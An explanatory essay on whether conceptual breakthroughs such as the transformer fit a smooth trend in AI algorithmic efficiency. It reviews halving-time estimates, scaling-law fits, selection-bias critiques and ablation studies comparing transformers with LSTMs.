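# Whether conceptual breakthroughs in AI fit a smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency

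## What is the yearly efficiency rate, and what is the objection to it?

The computing power needed to train an AI model to a fixed level of performance falls over time as researchers find better methods. The yearly efficiency rate is the factor by which it falls each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a widely used estimate for language models, that the requirement halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell a little under threefold a year. Many forecasters assume a similar rate will continue, multiply it by the expected growth in computing hardware, and use the product to estimate how capable AI will be in some later year. Critics object that the past progress came from a few inventions, and that nobody can predict when the next one will come.

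### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next.

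Loss is the model's average error at this task. The usual version, cross-entropy, takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token and averages it over a body of text. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 at that position, and one that gives it 0.1 scores 2.30, so lower is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

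Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gives the standard way to estimate it. For each token of training text, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.

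A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as the model, its training data and its compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the losses fell along smooth curves called power laws, in which multiplying compute by a given factor always lowers loss by the same percentage. On their fit, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. This regularity makes forecasting look possible, since a developer can estimate the loss of a large model from a series of small ones. But each formula describes one training method, and the curve moves when the method changes.

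The curves also cover only part of how developers now make a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of general text. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. The later stages, called post-training, shape how the model responds to its input. Pretraining used to take nearly all the compute. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that over the past year post-training has started to match and overtake pretraining in compute. Ho and colleagues deliberately measured only pretraining, so their eight-month figure leaves out improvements in post-training.

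### From a better method to a yearly rate

Suppose that researchers have an old method and a new one, and want to know how much better the new one is. Test scores make a poor unit, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test are different quantities. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert each improvement into the extra training compute that would have bought the same result. They call this the compute-equivalent gain, and it takes four steps to find:

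1. Train a model by the old method with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance that the new method reaches with the same compute C.
3. Find C′, the compute at which the old method would match the new one's result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Say the old method scores 50% on some test at 10²² FLOP and the new one scores 60% with the same compute. If the old method would need 5 × 10²² FLOP to reach 60%, the new method is a fivefold efficiency gain over it. The gain may differ if the new method is compared with a different baseline.

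Most of the difficulty is in step 3. Developers rarely train a huge model with an outdated method for comparison, so researchers either extrapolate from a scaling law or look for a larger published model. Davidson and colleagues did the latter, and often got only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, by an unknown margin. Davidson and colleagues also warn against reading too much into any one such number, because extra training compute helps with most tasks, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

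The gain can also depend on C. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, illustrates this with a graph of capability against training compute, on which a better method shifts the line to the left. If the new line is parallel to the old one, the gain is the same for small and large training runs. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the run, and the innovation is called scale-dependent.

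A yearly rate applies the same idea to everything that changed between two dates. Researchers seldom calculate it by combining the gains from individual innovations, because they cannot observe most of the improvements directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method to how economists estimate productivity. Economists take the growth in output, subtract what additional labour and capital explain, and attribute the remainder to better technology. For AI, the remainder is the improvement that growth in training compute does not explain, so it includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

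If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, efficiency grows each year by a factor of 2 to the power of 12/8, or about 2.83. A result that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start takes 1.25 × 10²³ after two years, an eighth of the original amount. A developer who still uses 10²⁴ FLOP after those two years gets a result that would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ with the earlier methods. That larger number is the effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date.

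### How forecasts use the rate

Physical compute has also been growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for the most advanced language models at 5× a year since 2020. That is 25× over two years, and multiplying it by the 8× from better methods gives 200× as much effective compute. A forecaster can then use a scaling law to estimate the effect on loss. On Kaplan and colleagues' fit, taken at face value, a 200× increase would lower the loss by about 23%.

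The result is sensitive to the halving time. Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over two years, a halving time of 5 months would change the 200 to about 700, and one of 14 months would change it to about 80. Even this range assumes a constant rate, so it doesn't cover the possibility that the rate changes.

Recent forecasts do much the same multiplication. Genewein and colleagues take 1.5× a year for cheaper computation, 2.5× for higher spending and 3× for better algorithms, get 11.25×, and round it down to 10× a year. They calculate that another decade at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Counted in powers of ten, the algorithmic factor supplies about 45% of their yearly growth, so an error in it would change the forecast considerably. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse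 combine 4.5× a year for physical compute with about 3× for training efficiency. They also consider a further 3× for post-training improvements, which would bring growth in effective compute to about 30× a year.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) lets the rate depend on how much compute goes into research experiments and how hard new ideas have become to find, rather than fixing it in advance. The output is still a single multiplier on training compute, which the model then converts into the length of task an AI system can complete.

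### The objection

Four inventions come up often in this dispute. Attention, the core of the transformer design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets a model draw directly on any earlier part of a text when it predicts the next token. Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained model on instructions paired with good responses, so that it carries out requests instead of just continuing the text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer, usually using a second model that predicts those preferences. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for reaching correct answers through long written reasoning, mostly in fields such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the answer.

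A critic would call each of these a breakthrough, meaning a single innovation that brings a several-fold gain or makes new kinds of task possible. On this view, the threefold yearly rate is an average over a few such breakthroughs, with slow improvement in between. The breakthroughs also did more than reduce compute. With instruction tuning and RLHF, language models went from completing text to doing what people asked, which is hard to describe as a reduction in FLOP. And since each breakthrough began with an idea, it is hard to predict from the dates of earlier ones when the next will come or how large it will be. A smooth trend extended to 2030 could therefore be far too high if no new idea arrives, or far too low if a big one does.

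The objection need not imply slower progress, although it sounds as if it does. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast of this type. As Scott Alexander describes it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra estimated how fast the industry's compute was growing, allowed for algorithmic progress, and compared the result with the compute that human-level AI might require. The forecast gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole method in an essay and, according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, expected AI sooner.

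The objection contains three claims, about history, measurement and forecasting. Each needs different evidence, and any one could be true even if the other two are false.

The historical claim that progress came in jumps would gain support if one or two innovations accounted for most of the measured gain, with little change in the years between them, and lose support if the gain came from dozens of small improvements spread fairly evenly over time. Researchers disagree about which happened. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, re-ran older and newer methods side by side and judged progress to be "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest". Genewein and colleagues mainly credit accumulated incremental changes. In a 2025 passage quoted in Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Anthropic's chief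 executive, Dario Amodei, described a mixture: frequent gains of about 1.2×, occasional ones of about 2×, and rarer ones of about 10×. It takes roughly thirteen gains of 1.2× to equal one tenfold gain, so his description fits either a smooth history or a jumpy one, depending on how many small gains there were.

The claim about measurement is that some jumps have no equivalent in compute. Step 3 of the compute-equivalent gain can test this. If the old method never matches the new one, however large the training run, then C′ does not exist and the gain cannot be calculated. If C′ does exist but is 5 times C on one test and 1,000 times C on another, no single number can represent the invention in a forecaster's multiplication. Either finding would support the claim. The claim would fail if larger models of the old type reached the same results at a similar multiple of C across most tests.

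Byrnes says that some important changes, including RLHF and reasoning training, are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that instruction tuning makes a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, applied the compute-equivalent gain to post-training improvements. If Byrnes is right, the efficiency rate could be steady and still not reflect part of what changed.

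Critics argue that nobody can foresee the next jump, and that the trend therefore gives false confidence. The second claim does not necessarily follow from the first, since an insurer can set a premium without knowing whose house will burn down. Evidence that specialists had failed to foresee the earlier inventions, and that trend forecasts had then missed by more than their stated ranges, would support the critics. Their case would be weaker if those forecasts had stayed within their ranges anyway, or if the inventions could have been foreseen some years ahead.

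Genewein and colleagues accept the first part but extrapolate anyway. They call it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts, meaning dramatic changes such as completely new architectures. They distinguish these from evolutions of the current paradigm, which many researchers are already working on. They describe the current paradigm as including instruction tuning, tuning by reinforcement learning and long reasoning at the time of use, so only the transformer, of the four inventions, is a plausible example of a shift. A critic could answer that the other three look like natural extensions mainly because they have already happened, and that a forecaster in 2019 would have had trouble classifying them as either shifts or evolutions.

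## Did researchers find a steady rate or assume one?

Researchers mostly assumed a steady rate. The eight-month halving time comes from a formula that assumes efficiency grows by the same factor every year. Ho and colleagues estimated that factor by fitting the formula to published results, and their one test for a change of pace was too weak to rule out modest changes. An earlier study of image classifiers measured efficiency without assuming a rate, and its results look more like a series of jumps with flat stretches between them.

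### Retraining image classifiers

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it takes to train a neural network to match AlexNet, whose 2012 results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, set off the current wave of interest in AI. Their target was 79.1% accuracy, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. For each of 15 later designs, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images processed in training to reach the target. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which works out to a halving every 16 months.

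These are the designs that held the record:

| Design | Year | Compute saving over AlexNet | Gain on the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× | – |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11× | 2.6× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21× | 1.9× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25× | 1.2× |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44× | 1.8× |

According to Hernandez and Brown, most researchers found the gains surprisingly regular. That seems fair over the full seven years. But GoogLeNet, from 2014, remained the most efficient design they tested until 2017. If the compute needed for training had halved every 16 months, it would have fallen by a factor of about 10 by early 2017, but the best design had reduced it by a factor of only 4.3.

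The steps can also come later than the ideas behind them. ResNet, a 2015 design, introduced shortcuts between layers known as residual connections. It needed about twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to match AlexNet's accuracy, so it never held the efficiency record. But ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both use residual connections, and Hernandez and Brown list these connections among the main sources of the 44-fold gain. So part of the benefit of a 2015 idea appears in 2017 or later, mixed with the effects of other changes.

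Some of the steps are no larger than the effect of routine choices in training. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how much a model is adjusted at each point in training, and this often raised the measured efficiency of a design by 2–4×. They also note that AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy about two-thirds of the way through training. If its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30× instead of 44×.

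Progress in translation looked faster. The transformer matched Seq2Seq, an English-to-French system from three years earlier, with 61 times less compute, which is equivalent to halving the compute needed every six months. But the comparison includes only two systems, so it can't show whether efficiency rose gradually between them.

A more serious problem for studying breakthroughs is that this method measures gains only after some model has reached the target. The 44× therefore leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier models. Hernandez and Brown think such first-time advances probably account for most progress, and suggest they could be gains of 100× or more. They guess, for example, that DQN, a method developed for Atari games, might have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first reached that level. These are guesses,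 but if they are even roughly right, the method misses much of the progress the critics have in mind.

### Adding the date to a scaling law

The result may also depend on the target. Older designs can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so newer ones appear to save little. A hard target may be out of reach for older designs however much compute they get, which makes the apparent saving enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the halving time could range from 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy to 0.7 months for one of 88%, this time counting only the model's first guess. Hernandez and Brown had found a smaller effect in their own data, where a harder target gave a halving time of 17 months instead of 16.

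Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by fitting a formula to published results for many image classifiers at once. For each model they had the accuracy, the training compute, the number of training images and the year. The formula predicts accuracy from effective compute and effective data, both of which grow in the formula by a fixed percentage a year. In the best fit, compute requirements halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

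They explain in an appendix that they fixed the percentage because they had too few models, most of them recent, to estimate efficiency separately for each year. They would have preferred yearly estimates, which could have shown a jump, but these would have been too noisy to use. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace really was constant, because "our data is simply not sufficiently high quality to answer such questions".

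### Fitting one rate to language models

Ho, Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard bodies of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They needed each model's loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, and had all four for about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023.

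They began with a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents a and b determine how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

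This law has no date in it, so Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities:

effective parameters = N × exp(g × t)

effective data = D × exp(h × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are constants. The formula treats a model from a later year like an older model with more parameters and more data. The steady rate is built in because the formula uses one g and one h for the whole period, so the fitted efficiency has to rise along a smooth exponential curve whatever the actual history was.

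The halving time follows from g and h, which are about 0.06 and 0.90 in the main fit. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two rates add up to 0.96 a year. At that rate, efficiency grows about 2.6× a year, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on random resamples of their data and got a median of 8.4 months. The split between parameters and data is much less certain than the total. Neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, but when one estimate is higher the other is lower, so their sum changes little.

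The researchers also tried about 90 variants of the formula (15 basic forms with six settings each). To compare them, they left out one model at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and checked how well it predicted the missing one. The main formula keeps its exponents fixed. A variant that also let the exponents change over time, so that the gain from better methods could depend on model size, predicted equally well, with an average squared error of 0.0486 for both. A form with separate exponents for transformers did slightly worse, at 0.050. When changing exponents were the only source of progress, the error rose to 0.063, about the same as for a formula with no progress at all.

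This is decent evidence that methods improved, because the best formulas that assumed no progress had errors about 30% larger. It is much weaker evidence that the improvement was steady. Apart from the separate exponents for transformers, the main variants treated progress as a smooth function of the date. None of them allowed efficiency to stay flat for a few years and then jump, so the comparison could not have favoured such a history.

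The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months comes from the paper's preprint. In the NeurIPS conference version, Ho and colleagues still put the halving time at around 8 months but widen the interval to 2 to 22 months at 90% confidence. That range corresponds to efficiency gains of about 1.5× to 64× per year.

Updated data explains some of the widening, but most of it seems to come from which interval Ho and colleagues chose to report. The preprint's interval describes the preferred formula alone, and pooling its ten best variants already gave 1.5 to 17.6 months. In the conference version, they report 3.3 to 11.3 months for the preferred formula, with a median of 6.1, and 1.7 to 22.5 months for the pooled variants. A forecaster who is unsure which formula is right should use the wider interval.

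### The test for a change of pace

Ho and colleagues checked whether the rate had changed. For each cutoff year from 2016 to 2020, they allowed one rate before the cutoff and another after it. In every case the median estimate showed faster progress after the cutoff. The difference was large only for 2017, the year the transformer appeared, and they concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. They add that the test is "statistically under-powered", so they could have missed weaker effects.

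The test provides some evidence against one version of the historical claim, that the transformer was the last big advance and little followed it. If that were true, progress should have been slower after a 2018 cutoff, but the estimated rate was slightly faster.

The test is poorly suited to finding jumps, though, because it checks for a lasting change in the growth rate, and a breakthrough might raise efficiency once without changing that rate. The large difference at 2017 is also hard to interpret because the dataset has few models from before that year. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot give reliable information about short periods or single innovations.

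### Labs with different methods

The formula's second assumption is that efficiency depends only on the date. Under this assumption, no company could have better algorithms than another company, or than a university group, in the same year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, considers this hard to believe.

If labs with better methods also make different choices about scale, the estimate is biased. Suppose two labs release equally good models in the same year, but one needed much less data because it has better methods. The formula doesn't account for the difference in methods, so the other lab's extra data appears to have achieved very little. Across many models, this would make data look less valuable than it is, and improvement from bigger datasets would count as algorithmic progress. If the labs with the best methods instead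 use the most data, the fit overestimates the value of data and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress.

Whitfill has one piece of evidence about the direction. In experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the methods fixed, the exponent b is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so if the fitted exponent is too small by a factor of nine, the estimated rate is too high by the same factor. Correcting it would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years, which is efficiency growth of about 12% a year.

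I would be a mistake to treat that as the corrected figure.

Whitfill calls it "very much a first-pass argument", since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One, offered by Ho and colleagues, is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where scaling laws with smaller and larger exponents look much alike. Whitfill also simulated the problem using the actual dataset sizes and dates. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when better methods were paired with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they were paired with less (a correlation of −0.5). The exact size of these errors depends on how much labs differ, which nobody has measured.

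In a 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, one of the original paper's two lead authors, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

### Lines through the cheapest models

Researchers can avoid such a formula by using a method closer to Hernandez and Brown's. They choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and draw a line through those models over time, whose slope is the rate. Ho and colleagues checked their main result this way and got halving times of about 15, 6 and 7 months, depending on which of three well-known models set the capability level.

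Aaron Scher applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. Scher measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate line for each of about a dozen scores on it. A weighted average of the slopes gave 60× per year, and the median gave 16×. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

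The individual slopes in the full results of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* vary widely. Compute requirements fell by about 16× a year for a score of 40, 30,000× for 45 and 2× for 50. The slope for 50 is based on two models released five weeks apart. A commenter on the post took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two unusually expensive models were driving the result, but withdrew that point when Scher removed them and the median stayed at 16×. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but said that even the low end was mostly above the 3× a year that Scher had previously believed.

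Much of the gap between 3× and 60× comes from measuring different things. Scher's figure includes post-training and measures how quickly others catch up with a result that a lab has already achieved. Matching a result is easier than achieving it first, partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. Such comparisons usually exclude the compute used to train the large model. Forecasting the most advanced systems requires the rate at which better methods extend what those systems can do, which Scher's estimate does not measure.

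The lines are no better than the formula as evidence of whether the rate was steady. They let the rate differ from one capability level to another, but each is still a straight line drawn through at most eight models. With so few points, a steady decline and two sudden drops can look the same.

### How large would a jump have to be?

Ho's 2026 survey found estimates from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including error bars. Ho's best guess, with post-training included, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho still thinks a rate of several times a year is likely, because different approaches all support it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise lists three sources with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on models that labs chose to build. Even a well-established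 average wouldn't show whether progress was steady or came in jumps.

Suppose that in one invented history, efficiency triples every year, while in another it repeatedly stays flat for three years and then jumps 27-fold. After nine years, efficiency has grown by a factor of almost 20,000 in both. Fitting a single exponential to either history would give growth of roughly threefold a year, and the difference between them would appear in the errors of the fit.

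Those errors could in principle expose the jumps, but other differences between models can affect perplexity about as much as a jump would. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so three years' worth arriving at once would lower it by about 27%. Changing how a model divides text into tokens can alone lower it by about 30%. In one experiment, including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in a training set of fixed size lowered perplexity on the Wikipedia test from 8.27 to 5.59, or 32%. A single result that beats the trend by this much could therefore reflect a breakthrough or a change in the text the model trained on.

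Averaging over many models would help if these differences were random, but some of them appeared all at once. Ho and colleagues think the switch to smaller tokens may exaggerate the improvement from about 2018, when the first GPT model came out. That is soon after the transformer appeared, so a jump in the data around then might be partly due to the smaller tokens. The average rate is less affected, since the halving time was almost unchanged, at 8.0 months, when they adjusted for the size of each model's vocabulary.

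Slow adoption would hide a real jump. If a new method brings a large gain but takes several years to spread, the average efficiency of published models rises gradually. Researchers kept publishing models of older types after 2017, and more than half of the models in the dataset are not transformers. A single innovation can also produce a smooth curve if its advantage grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how researchers could mistake that growing advantage for a series of new inventions.

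The data are therefore consistent with either steady progress or a few large jumps. They are evidence against some extreme histories, such as methods hardly improving at all or progress stopping after the transformer. Ho and colleagues' fit covers only pretraining, so of the four inventions in the dispute, only the transformer could have shown up in it. To study single innovations like the transformer, Ho and colleagues recommend experiments, in which researchers can change the method and hold everything else fixed.

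## How much of the measured gain comes from the transformer?

The transformer probably accounts for most of the measured gain if the baseline is the LSTM, the type of network that many earlier language models used. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for about 72% of the efficiency that pretraining had gained by 2023. But they measured the difference only in very small models, where the LSTM needed about 8 to 29 times as much compute as the transformer, and extrapolated to a gain of several hundredfold. On their account, much of the progress after 2017 came from using the transformer in ever larger training runs.

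### From recurrent networks to attention

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, which means it reads text one token at a time and updates a running summary after each one. The summary is a fixed-length list of numbers from which the network predicts the next token. The earliest recurrent networks tended to lose information quickly. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1997 LSTM design added gates, which are learned controls over how much of the summary the network keeps, overwrites and uses at each step.

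Gates help a recurrent network retain information, but it still has to preserve a name from 500 tokens ago through 500 updates to a summary of limited size. It also has to process tokens in order, finishing token 499 before it starts token 500, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once sits partly idle during training.

Attention lets a model use earlier tokens directly. For each token, the model calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives each of them a relevance score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

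output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … , with each wᵢ proportional to exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here q is the current token's query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of the query. If the text so far is "Maria left her keys at the office, so she drove back to the", the model can give "office" a high weight. It could do the same if the word had appeared 500 tokens earlier.

Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks before 2017. The transformer dropped the recurrence and alternated attention layers with layers that process each token separately. The whole text is known in advance during training, so a transformer can process all its tokens at the same time. This saves a lot of time on modern chips but doesn't change the number of operations, so a comparison in FLOP doesn't measure this speedup.

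### An estimate from published models

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain from the same published results they had used to estimate the eight-month halving time, which covered 103 transformers and 127 other models, largely recurrent networks such as LSTMs. They added a factor to their formula for the difference in loss between a transformer and another model with the same size, data and date. The transformer's loss was typically 4.6% lower. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so on their fit this small reduction is equivalent to 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×.

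Because gains of this kind multiply, researchers usually compare them on a logarithmic scale, where a 10× gain is half of a 100× total. Ho and colleagues extend their average rate across 2014 to 2023 and get a total gain of about 22,000×. On a log scale, the transformer's 7.2× is about 20% of that, or nearly two years of average progress. The transformer would then be a major advance, but everything else would account for about four-fifths of the gain.

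This method may underestimate the transformer's contribution. It assumes that the transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every model size, so the estimated gain barely depends on scale (6.6× at 10²² FLOP and 7.2× at 10²⁵). If the transformer's real advantage grows with compute, the formula would count much of that growth as part of the yearly rate of progress, because later models generally used more compute.

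Using separate exponents for transformers didn't improve the formula's predictions, but the data are too noisy for this to be strong evidence. Ho and colleagues warned that recent innovations might bring little or no benefit in much smaller models.

### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that Ho and colleagues had recommended. They began with ablations, replacing one part of a method with an older equivalent, retraining the model and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach a target loss. The model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and the target was 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

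| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer (pre-RMSNorm) | Rescaling them after it (post-RMSNorm) | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a procedure for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler procedure | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |

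The common schedules for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, differed by less than 5%.

The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older components, much like the 2017 original. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the modern transformer compared with an LSTM, the product of the separate gains was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

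They explain this with an analogy to cars. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T, because the other parts don't suit the engine. Someone who tested engines this way would overestimate how much the modern engine had contributed. The size of the overlap is uncertain, though, because the measured gains come from curves fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual runs gives 2.7× for the four components and 5.9× for the whole change from the LSTM. Both are still below the products, but 2.7× isn't far from 3.55×. If small improvements usually overlap, thirteen gains of 1.2× would combine to less than a tenfold gain.

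*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, describes ablations on a larger model, a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5×. Gundlach and colleagues class one of the three, FlashAttention, as saving time without reducing FLOP, so the reduction in FLOP may have been smaller than 3.5×.

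Josephson's team estimated that the transformer alone gives a gain of 10× to 50× or more with enough compute. Josephson suggests that innovations that need large amounts of compute produced perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. The 99% figure is more a judgement than a measurement, because the team sorted innovations partly by reading the literature and didn't train each one at several scales.

The gains found in small models leave most of the historical gain unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their 7.9× by rough estimates from other research: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result is about 76×, or 290 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000×.

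### Transformers against LSTMs as compute grows

The missing factor could come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained series of modern transformers, retro transformers and LSTMs. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained all the models on the same web text and the same tokens, and tuned the learning rate separately for each type. They then subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model could remove, from each loss and fitted a power law to the rest.

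The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With ten times the compute, the removable part of the loss falls by about 19% for the modern transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the components that researchers changed after 2017 gave roughly the same gain at every scale tested. Changing the optimiser from SGD to AdamW also made little difference to the exponent.

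In these experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the target loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the scale of 2017 training runs gives a gain of about 77×. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as slightly larger than earlier estimates, including one of 60× that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. But the 60× figure appears to be Hernandez and Brown's 61× for translation, which Ho and colleagues cite as an example. Ho and colleagues' own median estimate is 7.2×, and 77× lies well above their interval.

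Extending the curves to the scale of 2023, which Gundlach and colleagues take to be 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives these gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two rows make up 88% of the log gain. The third includes an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts models. The total works out to about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.83× for Ho and colleagues. That leaves a factor of 6.5 that might come from better data, better tokens, many smaller innovations or errors in the extrapolation. Earlier versions of the paper gave different totals, some for 2025.

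If these figures are right, they support the claim that a few inventions produced most of the measured progress, but they fit less well with the idea that it arrived in sudden jumps. At the scale of 2017, the switch to the transformer gave a gain of about 77×, which is a little over half of 3,360× on a log scale. Most of the rest built up over the following six years as training runs grew. The reconstruction also gives little information about 2012 to 2017, because it starts from a generic LSTM available in 2012, and Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the improvements made to LSTMs in between.

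### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. Under their rule, ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, a rule now called Chinchilla after their model. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule to small experiments, uncounted parameters, and a warm-up period that was the same length for every model.

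With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, Kaplan's rule for a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would give a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's formula would give about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain without training any models. They assumed Hoffmann's formula was correct, used it to find the loss of a model built by Kaplan's rule, and worked out how much compute a well-proportioned model would need to reach the same loss. Their equation gives a gain of about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated 2× to 4× for the largest models at the time.

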